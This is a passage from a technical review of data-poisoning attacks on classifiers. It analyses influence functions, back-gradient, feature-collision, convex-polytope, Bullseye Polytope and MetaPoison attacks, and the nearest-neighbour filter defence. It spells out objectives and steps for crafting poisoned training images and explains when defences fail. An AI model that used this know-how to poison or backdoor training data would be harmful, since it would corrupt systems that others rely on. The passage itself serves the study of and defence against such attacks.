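Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for real datasets is a correlation. The ratios separate the very vulnerable datasets from the rest, but they do not predict how much an attack raises the error. Adult has the highest values of both ratios, yet the attacks raised its error slightly more than they raised the error on MNIST 1–7. On Enron, a filter that limited the permitted points raised the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, but poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filter may have helped so little because it hardly changed the ratio of separation to spread.

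Clean error is an even worse guide to vulnerability. Adult has the highest clean error in the table and is hard to poison, while the filtered version of Enron has the lowest and is damaged the most by poisoning. A victim therefore can't infer from good accuracy on clean data that a classifier is safe.

A linear classifier's vulnerability also depends on its input features. Suya and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the networks' internal activations as inputs to a linear classifier that distinguishes trucks from ships. With a larger network and longer training, the classes were further apart relative to both their spread and the permitted range, and poisoning did less damage. Each of these two ratios had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. In this experiment, the attacker could poison only the linear classifier's training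 data, so the network that produced the features was trained on clean photographs.

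## What changes when the loss is not convex

Koh and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking neural networks to their non-convex training loss. But networks also differ from linear classifiers in capacity, the range of functions that a model can represent. A model with enough capacity can fit both the poisoned and the clean points, whether or not its loss is convex. Most networks have both high capacity and a non-convex loss, but small examples can have one without the other.

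### Non-convexity and capacity in one dimension

The one-weight model predicts the sign of wx. Three poisoned points at x = 40 make w negative, so the model misclassifies all 100 clean points at x = 1 and x = −1.

Replacing w with a product of two weights, uv, gives a two-layer network that can represent exactly the same straight lines as before but has a non-convex loss. On the clean data, the squared loss is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but 100 halfway between them, at u = v = 0. With the poison added, every pair of weights whose product is about −0.004 is a minimum. Small gradient steps lead to one of these pairs from any start except u = v, where the product remains a square and can only shrink to zero. A random start practically never has u = v exactly, so different seeds produce different parameters but the same wrong predictions, and the leverage is still 33.

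In the reverse case, the loss stays convex but the line can bend at x = −1 and x = 1. The model now has slope a between the bends, s to the right of them and t to the left. Its prediction is a linear function of these slopes, so the squared loss is convex. With a = 1 and s = −2/39, the prediction is 1 at x = 1 and falls to −1 at x = 40. The model fits all 103 points perfectly, and the poison does no damage.

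Moving the poisoned points farther out does not help the attacker much. The free slope s compensates for any distance, so each point influences a no more than a mislabeled point at x = 1 would. The attacker needs more than 100 poisoned points to make a negative, compared with three for the straight line.

| | Straight line | Line that can bend |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | One weight: leverage 33 | Three slopes: leverage 0 |
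| Non-convex loss | Two multiplied weights: leverage 33 from almost every start | Network that learns where to bend: leverage 0 if training fits every point |

The network's capacity, not non-convexity, protects the victim in this example. Real inputs have thousands of dimensions, and the function a network learns will not always bend where that would help the victim, so real networks may not reproduce the zeros in the table.

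### Why training runs end in different places

If two training runs on the same data have parameters that differ by a small amount d, then after one more gradient step of size η they differ by (1 − ηh)d, where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. On a bowl-shaped loss, h is positive, and with small steps the difference shrinks until the runs reach the same parameters. A non-convex loss also curves downwards in places, and there the difference grows. If h is −1 and η is 0.1, it grows by 10% per step, or about 300-fold in 60 steps. A new random start or a new order of the data can therefore lead training to a different minimum. A small change to a poisoned point can do the same, which makes the poison's effect hard to predict.

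Some of this variation comes from the model's spare capacity, not from non-convexity. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, so the loss has many minima instead of one. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that gradient descent on a quadratic loss then ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. The seed can therefore affect the outcome even when the loss is convex, by changing the starting point.

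Variation between training runs hurts an attacker only if it changes the predictions the attacker cares about. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, note that different starting points can give a network very different parameters with similar loss. Random differences in individual predictions tend to average out for an indiscriminate attacker, who needs errors anywhere among thousands of test points, but not for an attacker with a single target. Seed dependence alone is therefore a weaker objection to indiscriminate attacks than the 2018 remark suggests. It is a more serious objection to the influence and KKT attacks, because both rely on calculations with one particular set of trained parameters.

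### What influence estimates measure in a network

The influence attack relies at every step on an estimate of how the trained model responds to a change in one training point. Basu and colleagues tested such estimates by removing training points, continuing to train, and comparing the actual change in loss on a test point with the predicted change. They continued from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch, so a different initialization cannot explain the errors they found.

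On handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes for the test point with the highest loss was 0.95 for a small network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. For LeNet, a fairly small network, the correlation was 0.83 for that point and 0.28 for a test point with median loss. The pattern was less clear on the photographs of CIFAR-10, where most networks had correlations above 0.6 for the highest-loss point.

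Regularization and width also affected the rank correlation. In a tiny network that classified irises, it was 0.97 with regularization and 0.51 without. Widening such a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Basu and colleagues also found that the loss surface curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a linear prediction of the change less accurate.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. The actual changes were unreliable there too. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test point fell by 0.679, so ordinary training can hide the effect of a single image. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of groups of images instead, which is also closer to what a poisoner does.

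Bae and colleagues replied that influence estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

- Retraining from the original start may lead to a different minimum.
- Practical versions of the formula include a damping term, which makes the matrix invertible but also keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- Most networks have not converged when training stops, so further training changes them even if the data stay the same.

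Errors from the linear approximation and the approximate matrix inversion were much smaller. Of the three main causes, only the first depends on the loss having several minima, which a convex loss can also have.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the estimates do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a poisoned point z̃ added to n training points, it gives the parameters that solve

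$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta;\tilde z) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

Here θ_s is the parameters at the end of training, and f is the network's output. D penalizes changes in the outputs on the training data; for the squared loss, it is the squared change. The last term, with strength μ, penalizes changes in the parameters. The solution thus fits the new point while changing the training outputs and the parameters as little as possible.

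The table compares influence estimates with three ways of measuring the effect of removing one image of a handwritten digit. Each number is the correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
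| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 different images, so the individual figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but their contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance. Even retraining from the original initialization with the same seed gave results unrelated to the estimates.

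Bae and colleagues suggest that the PBRF can be used to design poisoning attacks. It suits targeted attacks better than indiscriminate ones. A targeted attacker wants to change one prediction and leave the rest alone, which is roughly what the PBRF measures, particularly if the victim fine-tunes an existing network. An indiscriminate attacker wants to change the predictions that the PBRF holds in place. Such an attacker also needs many poisoned points, and Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation became much less accurate as they removed more training points at once.

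Later research on tracing predictions to training data has largely built on this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined for networks with more parameters than the data can determine, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that it performs poorly in practice. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups of training points and judges its estimates against the PBRF instead of the retrained model. An estimate can therefore score well by current standards without predicting how a poisoned training set will affect a victim who trains from scratch.

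### Fitting poisoned and clean points together

In the three-slope example, the model fitted the poison without losing anything it had learned from the clean data. The strongly regularized linear classifiers on the Enron emails could not fit both, but a large network has much more capacity to do so.

A flexible model can still make mistakes close to the poison. Suppose the model joins neighbouring training points with straight lines, and clean points with label +1 lie at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on. A poisoned point at 1.05 with label −1 makes the prediction negative only between 1.025 and 1.075, which is half of one gap. If each gap contains 1/n of the test points, εn poisoned points in different gaps cause an error of ε/2, so the leverage is 0.5. An attacker who finds wider gaps can get more leverage, but placing a point far away no longer helps.

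Mallinar and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "tempered overfitting" for this kind of behaviour. A tempered model fits every label, including the wrong ones, and its test error stays between the best achievable level and the level of guessing, however much data it has. In benign overfitting, the extra error disappears as the amount of data grows, and in catastrophic overfitting, the wrong labels raise the error to the level of guessing. If a network is tempered in the way the straight-line example is, mislabeled points scattered among ordinary data should have a leverage of around 1 or less.

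Experiments with random labels found far lower leverage. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly, though it needed a larger dataset to do so. The poisoning fraction was 10,000% and the error rose by less than ten percentage points, so the leverage was below 0.001.

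Counting the labels explains much of this result. With ten classes, 100 random labels include about ten of each digit, so adding the clean example gives the correct digit about 11 labels and every other digit about ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for certain networks. These networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow if wrong labels are equally likely to fall on any other class and make up less than (K − 1)/K of all labels, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits, the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in Rolnick and colleagues' mixture were wrong.

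Random label errors cancel out because they are uncoordinated, but an attacker can coordinate his. If he added two copies of every image of a seven with the label "one", the wrong label would outnumber the correct one and prevail. That takes far more poison than a high-leverage attack can use, but it shows that the tolerance depends on the pattern of the noise. Linear models tolerate random label errors too. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017), adding 1% of randomly mislabeled digits raised the error of logistic regression only from 2% to 2.1%, while points designed to do harm raised it to 4.3%. Robustness to label noise is therefore weak evidence that a network will resist carefully chosen poison.

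Poisoning methods that need a bad model to aim at are harder to use when the loss is not convex. The parameters of such a model, called decoy parameters, usually come from training on mislabeled points. Lu and colleagues remark that they are hard to obtain for neural networks, which appear to be robust to flipped labels.

### Computing an attack through the training steps

Influence estimates would take a lot of computation even if they were accurate. The matrix of second derivatives for a network with 450,000 parameters has about 200 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Approximate methods avoid storing the matrix, but they still require training to reach a minimum almost exactly, and the attacker has to retrain each time he moves a point.

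In the **back-gradient attack**, Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the fully trained model with the result of a fixed number of training steps. If each step changes the parameters smoothly, the attacker can follow the effect of a poisoned point x̃ from one step to the next:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;\tilde x), \qquad \frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial \tilde x} = (I-\eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \tilde x} - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L(\theta_t;\tilde x)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

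The starting parameters do not depend on x̃, so their derivative with respect to x̃ begins at zero. At each step, the factor I − ηH_t carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the last term adds the direct effect of the current one. Where the loss is shaped like a bowl, the derivative settles at the value given by the influence formula. In a flat direction it can keep growing with every step, and where the loss curves downwards it can grow exponentially, as differences between runs do.

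The attacker needs this derivative only to find how the final test loss changes with x̃, so he can work backwards from the test loss through the steps without building the full matrix of derivatives. Because storing the parameters from every step would take a lot of memory, Muñoz-González and colleagues recompute them by undoing the gradient steps one at a time. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and they used between 60 and 200 steps in their experiments on linear models and small networks.

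Differentiating through a fixed sequence of smooth training steps solves the problem of the undefined derivative, since such a sequence has a derivative even if the loss has many minima. But the result applies to one starting point and one number of steps, so it may no longer describe the victim's training if the victim uses another seed or trains for much longer.

A non-convex loss gave small networks little protection in experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues. They first attacked small classifiers trained on 100 emails. When 15% of the training data were poisoned, an ε of about 18%, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear models and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. Leverage was therefore at most 1.7 for the linear models and 1.4 for the network, even assuming zero clean error. On a ransomware dataset, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

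They then attacked a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 450,000 parameters. They added ten poisoned images to a training set of 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Over five random splits of the data, the network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack on logistic regression raised the error by 2.3 percentage points, a leverage of 2.3.

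Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that deep networks seem more resilient, at least in this simple case. The network had more capacity than logistic regression as well as a non-convex loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The attack may also have been weak, since it optimized one poisoned image at a time and made only two passes over the set of ten. The finished images were visually indistinguishable from the ones it started with, whereas those designed against logistic regression had clearly changed. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this difference, but a search that made little progress would also leave the images nearly unchanged.

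The poison did not transfer between the two models. Images designed against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and images designed against the network harmed logistic regression no more than random mislabeling did. An attacker therefore could not save effort by designing poison against a linear model and using it on this network.

### Could a poisoned point trap training?

Non-convexity could also help the attacker, if a poisoned point can trap training in a bad minimum. Koh and colleagues raise this risk again when they discuss defences. A surrogate loss with an upper limit would restrict the pull of any one point, but it would not be convex, so the attacker could try to push training towards a bad minimum.

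It is easy to construct an example on paper in which one poisoned point permanently stops a network unit from learning from clean data. The unit outputs max(0, wx), and the clean examples have x = 1 and label 1. Training has reached w = 0.5 when it processes a poisoned point with x = 40 and label −1. The gradient of the squared loss at that point is 2 × (20 + 1) × 40 = 1,680, so one step with learning rate 0.01 moves w to −16.3. The unit now outputs zero for every positive input, and its gradient is zero as well, so no number of clean examples can change w.

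Real networks are harder to trap in this way. They have many units, pixel values cannot be 40 times larger than normal, and many trainers limit the size of each step. The back-gradient attack follows the path of training, so it could in principle have found points that divert it, but it barely raised the convolutional network's error. Basu and colleagues' observation that different starts lead to similar losses also suggests that bad minima are uncommon in ordinary training, although an attacker might still be able to create one. A network stuck in a bad minimum would usually fit its own training data poorly, which the victim can see without any clean test data, and retraining with a new seed might be enough to escape.

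## Targeted attacks that place points near the test point

Targeted attackers place their poisoned points close to the input they want misclassified, rather than far from the clean data. Koh and colleagues (2018) describe these points as resembling the target but having a different label. How much this protects an attack from unpredictable training depends on the kind of resemblance.

### Three kinds of resemblance

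Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The simplest method is to add a **mislabeled copy** to the training data, which is the same photograph, or a nearly identical one, with the label "ship". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, note that a network that overfits the copy will misclassify the target. An exact copy produces the same output as the target whatever the parameters are, so every training run that fits the copy gets the target wrong, regardless of the random seed or the shape of the loss. However, the attacker has to control the labels, and anyone who looks at the image can see that its label is wrong.

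In a **clean-label attack**, the poisoned point is correctly labeled, such as a photograph of a ship with the label "ship". The attacker alters the photograph slightly so that its features, the network's internal activations before the last layer, nearly match those of the test image, a frog. The two images resemble each other only in the feature space of a particular network.

In a **backdoor attack**, the poisoned points resemble the test point only in sharing a trigger, such as a bright sticker or a certain type of sunglasses. A trigger consists of pixels, so it does not depend on one network's features. Koh and colleagues cite two backdoor attacks that needed no knowledge of the victim's model, one of which needed no knowledge of the training data either.

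The 2018 description literally fits the mislabeled copy of the test point. It fits clean-label attacks only if resemblance means closeness in feature space, and backdoors only if sharing a trigger counts as resemblance. The claim that resemblance avoids the problem of unpredictable parameters is true by construction for the copy, but for clean-label attacks it depends on whether the victim's training preserves the features.

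### Attacks on a convex last layer

Victims who fine-tune a network often freeze every layer except the last. The victim then trains only a linear classifier on fixed features, and the classifier's loss is convex. An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data therefore avoids the difficulties of a non-convex loss, although the finished model is a deep network.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a victim of this kind. They froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, an image network, and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The classifier labeled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. They targeted each of the 591 separately, using influence functions to find a change to one training photograph that would raise the loss on the target, and retrained the top layer after every step. The changes were too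 small to alter the stored 8-bit pixel values. Changing one training photograph flipped the prediction for 57% of the targets, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

This is the influence attack aimed at a single test point, and nothing in it requires the poisoned point to end up near the target. For logistic regression, the estimated effect of a training point with features x on a test point with features x_test is proportional to

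$$x_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

where H is again the Hessian of the training loss. Its inverse gives most weight to directions in which the other training points vary little, because moving the boundary in those directions costs the model little elsewhere. Koh and Liang observed that their attack moved the training photograph in such a direction. In feature space, it moved about as far as a typical training photograph lies from the centre of its class. They also found that some of the photographs that most helped the network to recognize a fish were of dogs that looked nothing like it to the network. Their success therefore owes at least as much to convexity as to resemblance. They expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

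### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues made resemblance the explicit goal. Their attack, **feature collision**, has three steps:

1. The attacker picks the target x_t and a base image x_b from the class that he wants the target to receive.
2. Starting from the base image, he searches for a poisoned image x_p that has nearly the same features as the target but still looks like the base image.
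3. He adds x_p to the training data, where it receives the label of the base image because that is what a human sees in it.

The second step minimizes

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

where φ(x) stands for the features of x. The first term pulls the image towards the target in feature space. The second penalizes visible changes to the base image, and β sets the balance between the two. Both terms can be small at once because the features are a complicated function of thousands of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large movement in feature space.

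A network trained only on clean data would put x_p in the target's class, since its features lie among those of that class. But x_p has the label of the base class, so training has to correct this apparent mistake. With frozen features, the poisoned point cannot move, and the boundary has to move past it. The target is not in the training set, so no term in the loss keeps it on its old side. Let the last layer assign the base class when wᵀφ(x) + w₀ is positive. Then

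$$w^{\top}\phi(x_t)+w_0 \;\ge\; w^{\top}\phi(x_p)+w_0-\|w\|\,\|\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\|$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the poisoned point is closer to the target than to the boundary. In that case, the boundary has moved past the target too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, again with 1,800 clean training photographs. They added one poisoned image (ε = 0.06%) and repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Test accuracy, which was 99.5% without poisoning, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

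The inequality holds for whatever w the victim learns, so, as the 2018 remark suggests, the attacker need not predict the last layer's parameters. But it helps only if training puts the poisoned point on the intended side of the decision boundary by some margin. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them, and the optimizer was sure to find a fit because the loss is convex. They do not expect 100% success on frozen networks in general.

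### Surrounding the target when the network is unknown

Feature collision requires the victim's feature extractor, and an image whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) therefore surrounds the target with several poisoned points in feature space instead of trying to make each one match it.

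The idea is easiest to see on a line, where a linear classifier is just a threshold. Suppose the target has the feature value 0. A single poisoned point at 0.5 leaves room for a threshold at 0.25, which separates it from the target. Two poisoned points at −3 and 3 are much farther away, but any threshold that puts both in the ship class puts everything between them there as well. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. Every linear classifier that gives k poisoned points the same label also gives it to the target if, and only if, the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

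$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1$$

If the target is a weighted average of the poisoned points, a linear classifier gives it the same weighted average of their scores, so its score is positive whenever all of theirs are. If the target lies outside the solid that the poisoned points span, some flat boundary separates it from all of them. This solid is a convex polytope, which gives the **convex polytope attack** its name.

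Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's features, he trains m substitute networks on similar data and looks for poisoned points that surround the target in all of them:

$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\},\,\{c_j^{(i)}\}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j} c_j^{(i)}\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

subject to a limit on how much each pixel may change. The weights can differ between networks, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each. The division by the squared length of the target's features prevents a network with large activations from dominating the sum.

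The guarantee rarely applies exactly to a real victim. Five points span at most four dimensions, while the feature space has hundreds or thousands, so the target will almost never lie inside their polytope in a network the attacker has not seen. Being close to the polytope may be enough, and it is easier to get the target close to a polytope than to a single point.

Zhu and colleagues tested feature collision and the convex polytope attack on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The victim's network had learned its features from 48,000 of the photographs, and the victim then trained a new last layer on 500 others. Five of these 500 were poisoned photographs of ships (ε = 1%). The targets were 50 photographs of frogs, each attacked separately. The victim's network had one of eight architectures. The attacker's substitute networks used six of these, trained with different random seeds,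 but not the other two. Feature collision succeeded on at most half of the targets for every architecture, while the convex polytope attack succeeded on close to half or more for most of them. The victim's overall accuracy hardly changed.

In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in the objective. It reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, so the search can stop with the target just inside the boundary. On the line, poisoned points at −0.01 and 6 would satisfy it, but a shift of 0.02 in the victim's features would leave the target outside. Their attack fixes every weight at 1/k, so the objective is smallest when the target lies at the average of the poisoned points. To check that centring was what helped, they also tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. Success rates were generally higher when the weights were more equal, especially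 on unfamiliar architectures.

With frozen features and a shortened search, Bullseye Polytope fooled 42.5% of the victims with five poisoned points, compared with 37.25% for the convex polytope attack. The table lists Bullseye Polytope's results for different numbers of poisoned points among the 500 images, averaged over the 50 targets and eight networks.

| Poisoned points | ε | Attacks that succeeded | Poisoned points classified as intended | Overall test accuracy |
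|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 28.0% | 82.3% | 91.92% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 42.5% | 84.5% | 91.76% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 49.5% | 86.6% | 91.67% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 57.75% | 89.0% | 91.60% |

Between a ninth and a sixth of the poisoned points did not receive the label that the guarantee requires. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failures to clean frog photographs among the victim's 500 images that lay close to the target. These photographs kept the target in its own class and sometimes pulled poisoned points into that class. Increasing the pixel changes beyond a certain size did not help. Adding more poisoned points did help, although they did not surround the target more accurately. Aghakhani and colleagues think the extra points made it more likely that the poisoned points near the target would outnumber the clean frogs.

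All of these attacks assume that the attacker's substitute networks were trained on the same photographs as the victim's network. When the training sets had no photographs in common, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to 20–25%. Resemblance in feature space therefore carries over only partly to other networks, even when the victim keeps the features fixed.

### When the victim retrains the whole network

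If all layers can change, the network can fit the poisoned point by moving it in feature space instead of moving the decision boundary. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small version of AlexNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They altered a photograph of a frog so that its features nearly matched those of a target photograph of an airplane, then retrained every layer. The boundary barely moved, but the early layers changed so that the poisoned frog returned to the other frogs in feature space while the target stayed with the airplanes.

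The two photographs look different, so a network with enough capacity can learn features that tell them apart. Feature collision exploits a flaw in the features, and retraining repairs it. The obstacle to the attack is the network's capacity rather than non-convexity, as it was for the line that can bend. Results from Zhu and colleagues also suggest this. When they surrounded the target only in the features before the last layer and the victim retrained the whole network, almost every attack failed. None succeeded on ResNet-50, although the attacker had trained substitutes with that architecture. The highest success rate was on ResNet-18, a smaller network that the attacker had not used as a substitute.

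Shafahi and colleagues got around the problem by blending a faint image of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, before computing the collision. They also used many different base images, so that the network would have to find features that separate all of them from the target. With 50 poisoned images (an ε of 0.1%), about 60% of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded, based on 30 trials, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the network had recognized least confidently. They describe the loss of overall accuracy as unnoticeable.

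The boundary also stayed in place in these successful attacks, but this time the target moved with the poisoned images into the wrong class. Blending makes the attack more like adding a mislabeled copy of the target, because the poisoned images now share pixels with the target as well as features. In a test on one target, the attack failed without the blending, the collision, or varied base images.

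Zhu and colleagues instead surrounded the target at several depths of the network, so that it would stay surrounded at other depths if one layer's features changed. With five poisoned images among 500, this raised the success rate above 60% on each of the four architectures used for the attacker's substitute networks. The rate remained low on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from those four. Centring the target at each depth, as Bullseye Polytope does, helped more here than centring did with frozen features. Bullseye Polytope's average success rate over eight networks was 18 percentage points higher than that of the convex polytope attack, and 27 points higher when the attacker averaged the features over three random variants of each substitute. Neither attack had much effect on overall accuracy.

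In all of these experiments, the victim started from trained weights and adjusted them in small steps, so its features had little chance to drift far from those the attacker had planned for. Training from random parameters is a much harder test for the attacks. In an independent benchmark that trained victims this way, all three attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials on CIFAR-10, though Bullseye Polytope reached 44% on a second dataset.

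### The nearest-neighbour defence

If these attacks work by placing points with the wrong label among clean points of the target's class, a victim should be able to find those points by checking each point's neighbours. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built such a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For every training image, it finds the k nearest training images in the feature space of a network trained on clean data. It removes the image before training if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours.

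The choice of k depends on how many poisoned points there are, because they can be each other's neighbours. If k is 4, a poisoned ship next to four other poisoned ships has mostly ships around it. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned points, they cannot form a majority. Classes usually cluster tightly in feature space, so the target's class wins the vote. The victim does not know how many poisoned points there are, but Peri and colleagues found that any k between one and two times the size of a class worked well. Much larger values removed too many clean images.

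They tested the filter only on attacks that had succeeded without it. Against feature collision with blended targets, it removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against the convex polytope attack, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. No attack succeeded after filtering. A second filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, found 509 of the 510 convex polytope images but only 395 of the 800 feature collision images. The filter based on neighbours' labels was therefore more consistent across the two attacks.

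This is direct evidence that the poisoned points sit where the attack intends them to, inside the target's class in feature space. Peri and colleagues caution that the filter might fail against an attack that doesn't produce this clustering. Aghakhani and colleagues later found cases where the filter is less effective. With k = 1, 20.5% of Bullseye Polytope attacks with five poisoned points still succeeded, compared with 6.75% of convex polytope attacks, though k = 10 stopped them all. When the poisoned points outnumbered the clean images of the target's class, most of them passed the filter. The filter also worked poorly when the target belonged to none of the victim's classes, because no cluster of correctly labelled images surrounded the poison. When the targets were photographs of flowers, 66% of attacks succeeded even with k = 50. In both situations the poisoned points escape because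 they outnumber the clean points around them.

### Why nearness keeps leverage low

The need to win locally limits how much general damage each point can do. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs that a single poisoned point causes the model to misclassify. If each poisoned point affects different inputs, εn of them raise the error rate by εnq, and dividing by ε gives

$$\text{leverage} = nq$$

Because clean training points come from the same distribution as the test inputs, nq is the expected number of clean training points in the region a poisoned point captures. A leverage of 7, as on the Enron emails, means that each poisoned email captures a region expected to contain seven clean ones. In a linear model, a distant point can do this because its influence grows with its distance. A poisoned point next to the target is surrounded by correctly labelled points, and if the network fits those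 too, the poisoned point can capture only the gap between them. In the earlier example of a model that joins neighbouring points with straight lines, it captured half the gap, so its leverage was 0.5. If it takes several poisoned points to capture one region, leverage is lower still.

This limit is clearer with the nearest-neighbour filter. To attack a whole CIFAR-10 class despite the filter, an attacker would need roughly as many poisoned points as the class has clean ones, an ε of about 10%. Even if the network then misclassified every test image in that class, overall test error would rise by no more than ten percentage points, so the leverage would be at most about 1.

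Measured values are mostly well below that. The attack with 50 blended images would have a leverage of 0.1 if it always succeeded and changed nothing else, so at a 60% success rate its expected leverage is 0.06. The Bullseye Polytope results include side effects on other images. Going from three to ten poisoned points raised ε by 1.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, a leverage of about 0.2.

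Feature collision on the dog-and-fish task is an exception. One poisoned image among 1,800 lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 test photographs. That is a leverage of 3.6 (2.7 to 4.5 given the rounding), not far below the values for Enron. The network's last layer fitted every training photograph, but its boundary is flat and cannot bend around the target. The boundary had to rotate by 23 degrees to take in the poisoned point, and some photographs elsewhere crossed it along with the target. Placing poison near the target therefore confines the damage only if the model is flexible enough to change its predictions there without changing them elsewhere. Shafahi and colleagues used one poisoned point at a time, so their experiment does not establish whether the leverage would stay as high with 3% poison.

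## How reliable targeted attacks are

If Koh and colleagues were right in 2018, a poisoned point near the target should work whichever minimum the victim's training reaches. Feature collision and its successors work when the victim keeps most of a pretrained network, but they usually fail when the victim trains from random parameters. Two methods from 2020 often succeed in the second case, so they are a better test of whether targeted attacks avoid the difficulties of non-convex training.

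### What a success rate averages over

The trials behind a success rate can differ in random seed, network architecture, training length, choice of target and data augmentation (the random flips and crops that many trainers apply to training images). A single percentage doesn't show which of these determines whether an attack works.

If a researcher trains ten victim models for each of ten targets and counts 50 successes, the attack may have succeeded in every run on five targets and in none on the other five, or in half of the runs on each target. In the first case, an attacker with one of the five vulnerable targets can expect the error to return whenever the victim retrains. In the second, the chance that the error appears in five retrainings in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

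### Simulating training at many stages

The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues followed the poison's effect through at least 60 training steps, but only from one starting point. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulated just two steps at a time and started from many networks. Their attack slightly alters correctly labelled training images, and it repeats the last three of these steps:

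1. The attacker trains 24 networks to different stages, from nearly untrained to about 24 passes through the data.
2. From a copy of each network, he simulates two training steps on clean and poisoned images together. He then measures the loss on the target with the wrong label he wants it to receive.
3. He adjusts the poisoned images to reduce the average of these losses.
4. He trains each network for one more pass through the clean data. A network that has reached the last stage starts again from new random parameters.

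For one network with parameters θ₀, the two simulated steps are

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0;D_c\cup D_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1;D_c\cup D_p)$$

and the attacker updates the poison with

$$D_p\leftarrow D_p-\frac{\beta}{M}\,\nabla_{D_p}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta_2^{(m)};x_t,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

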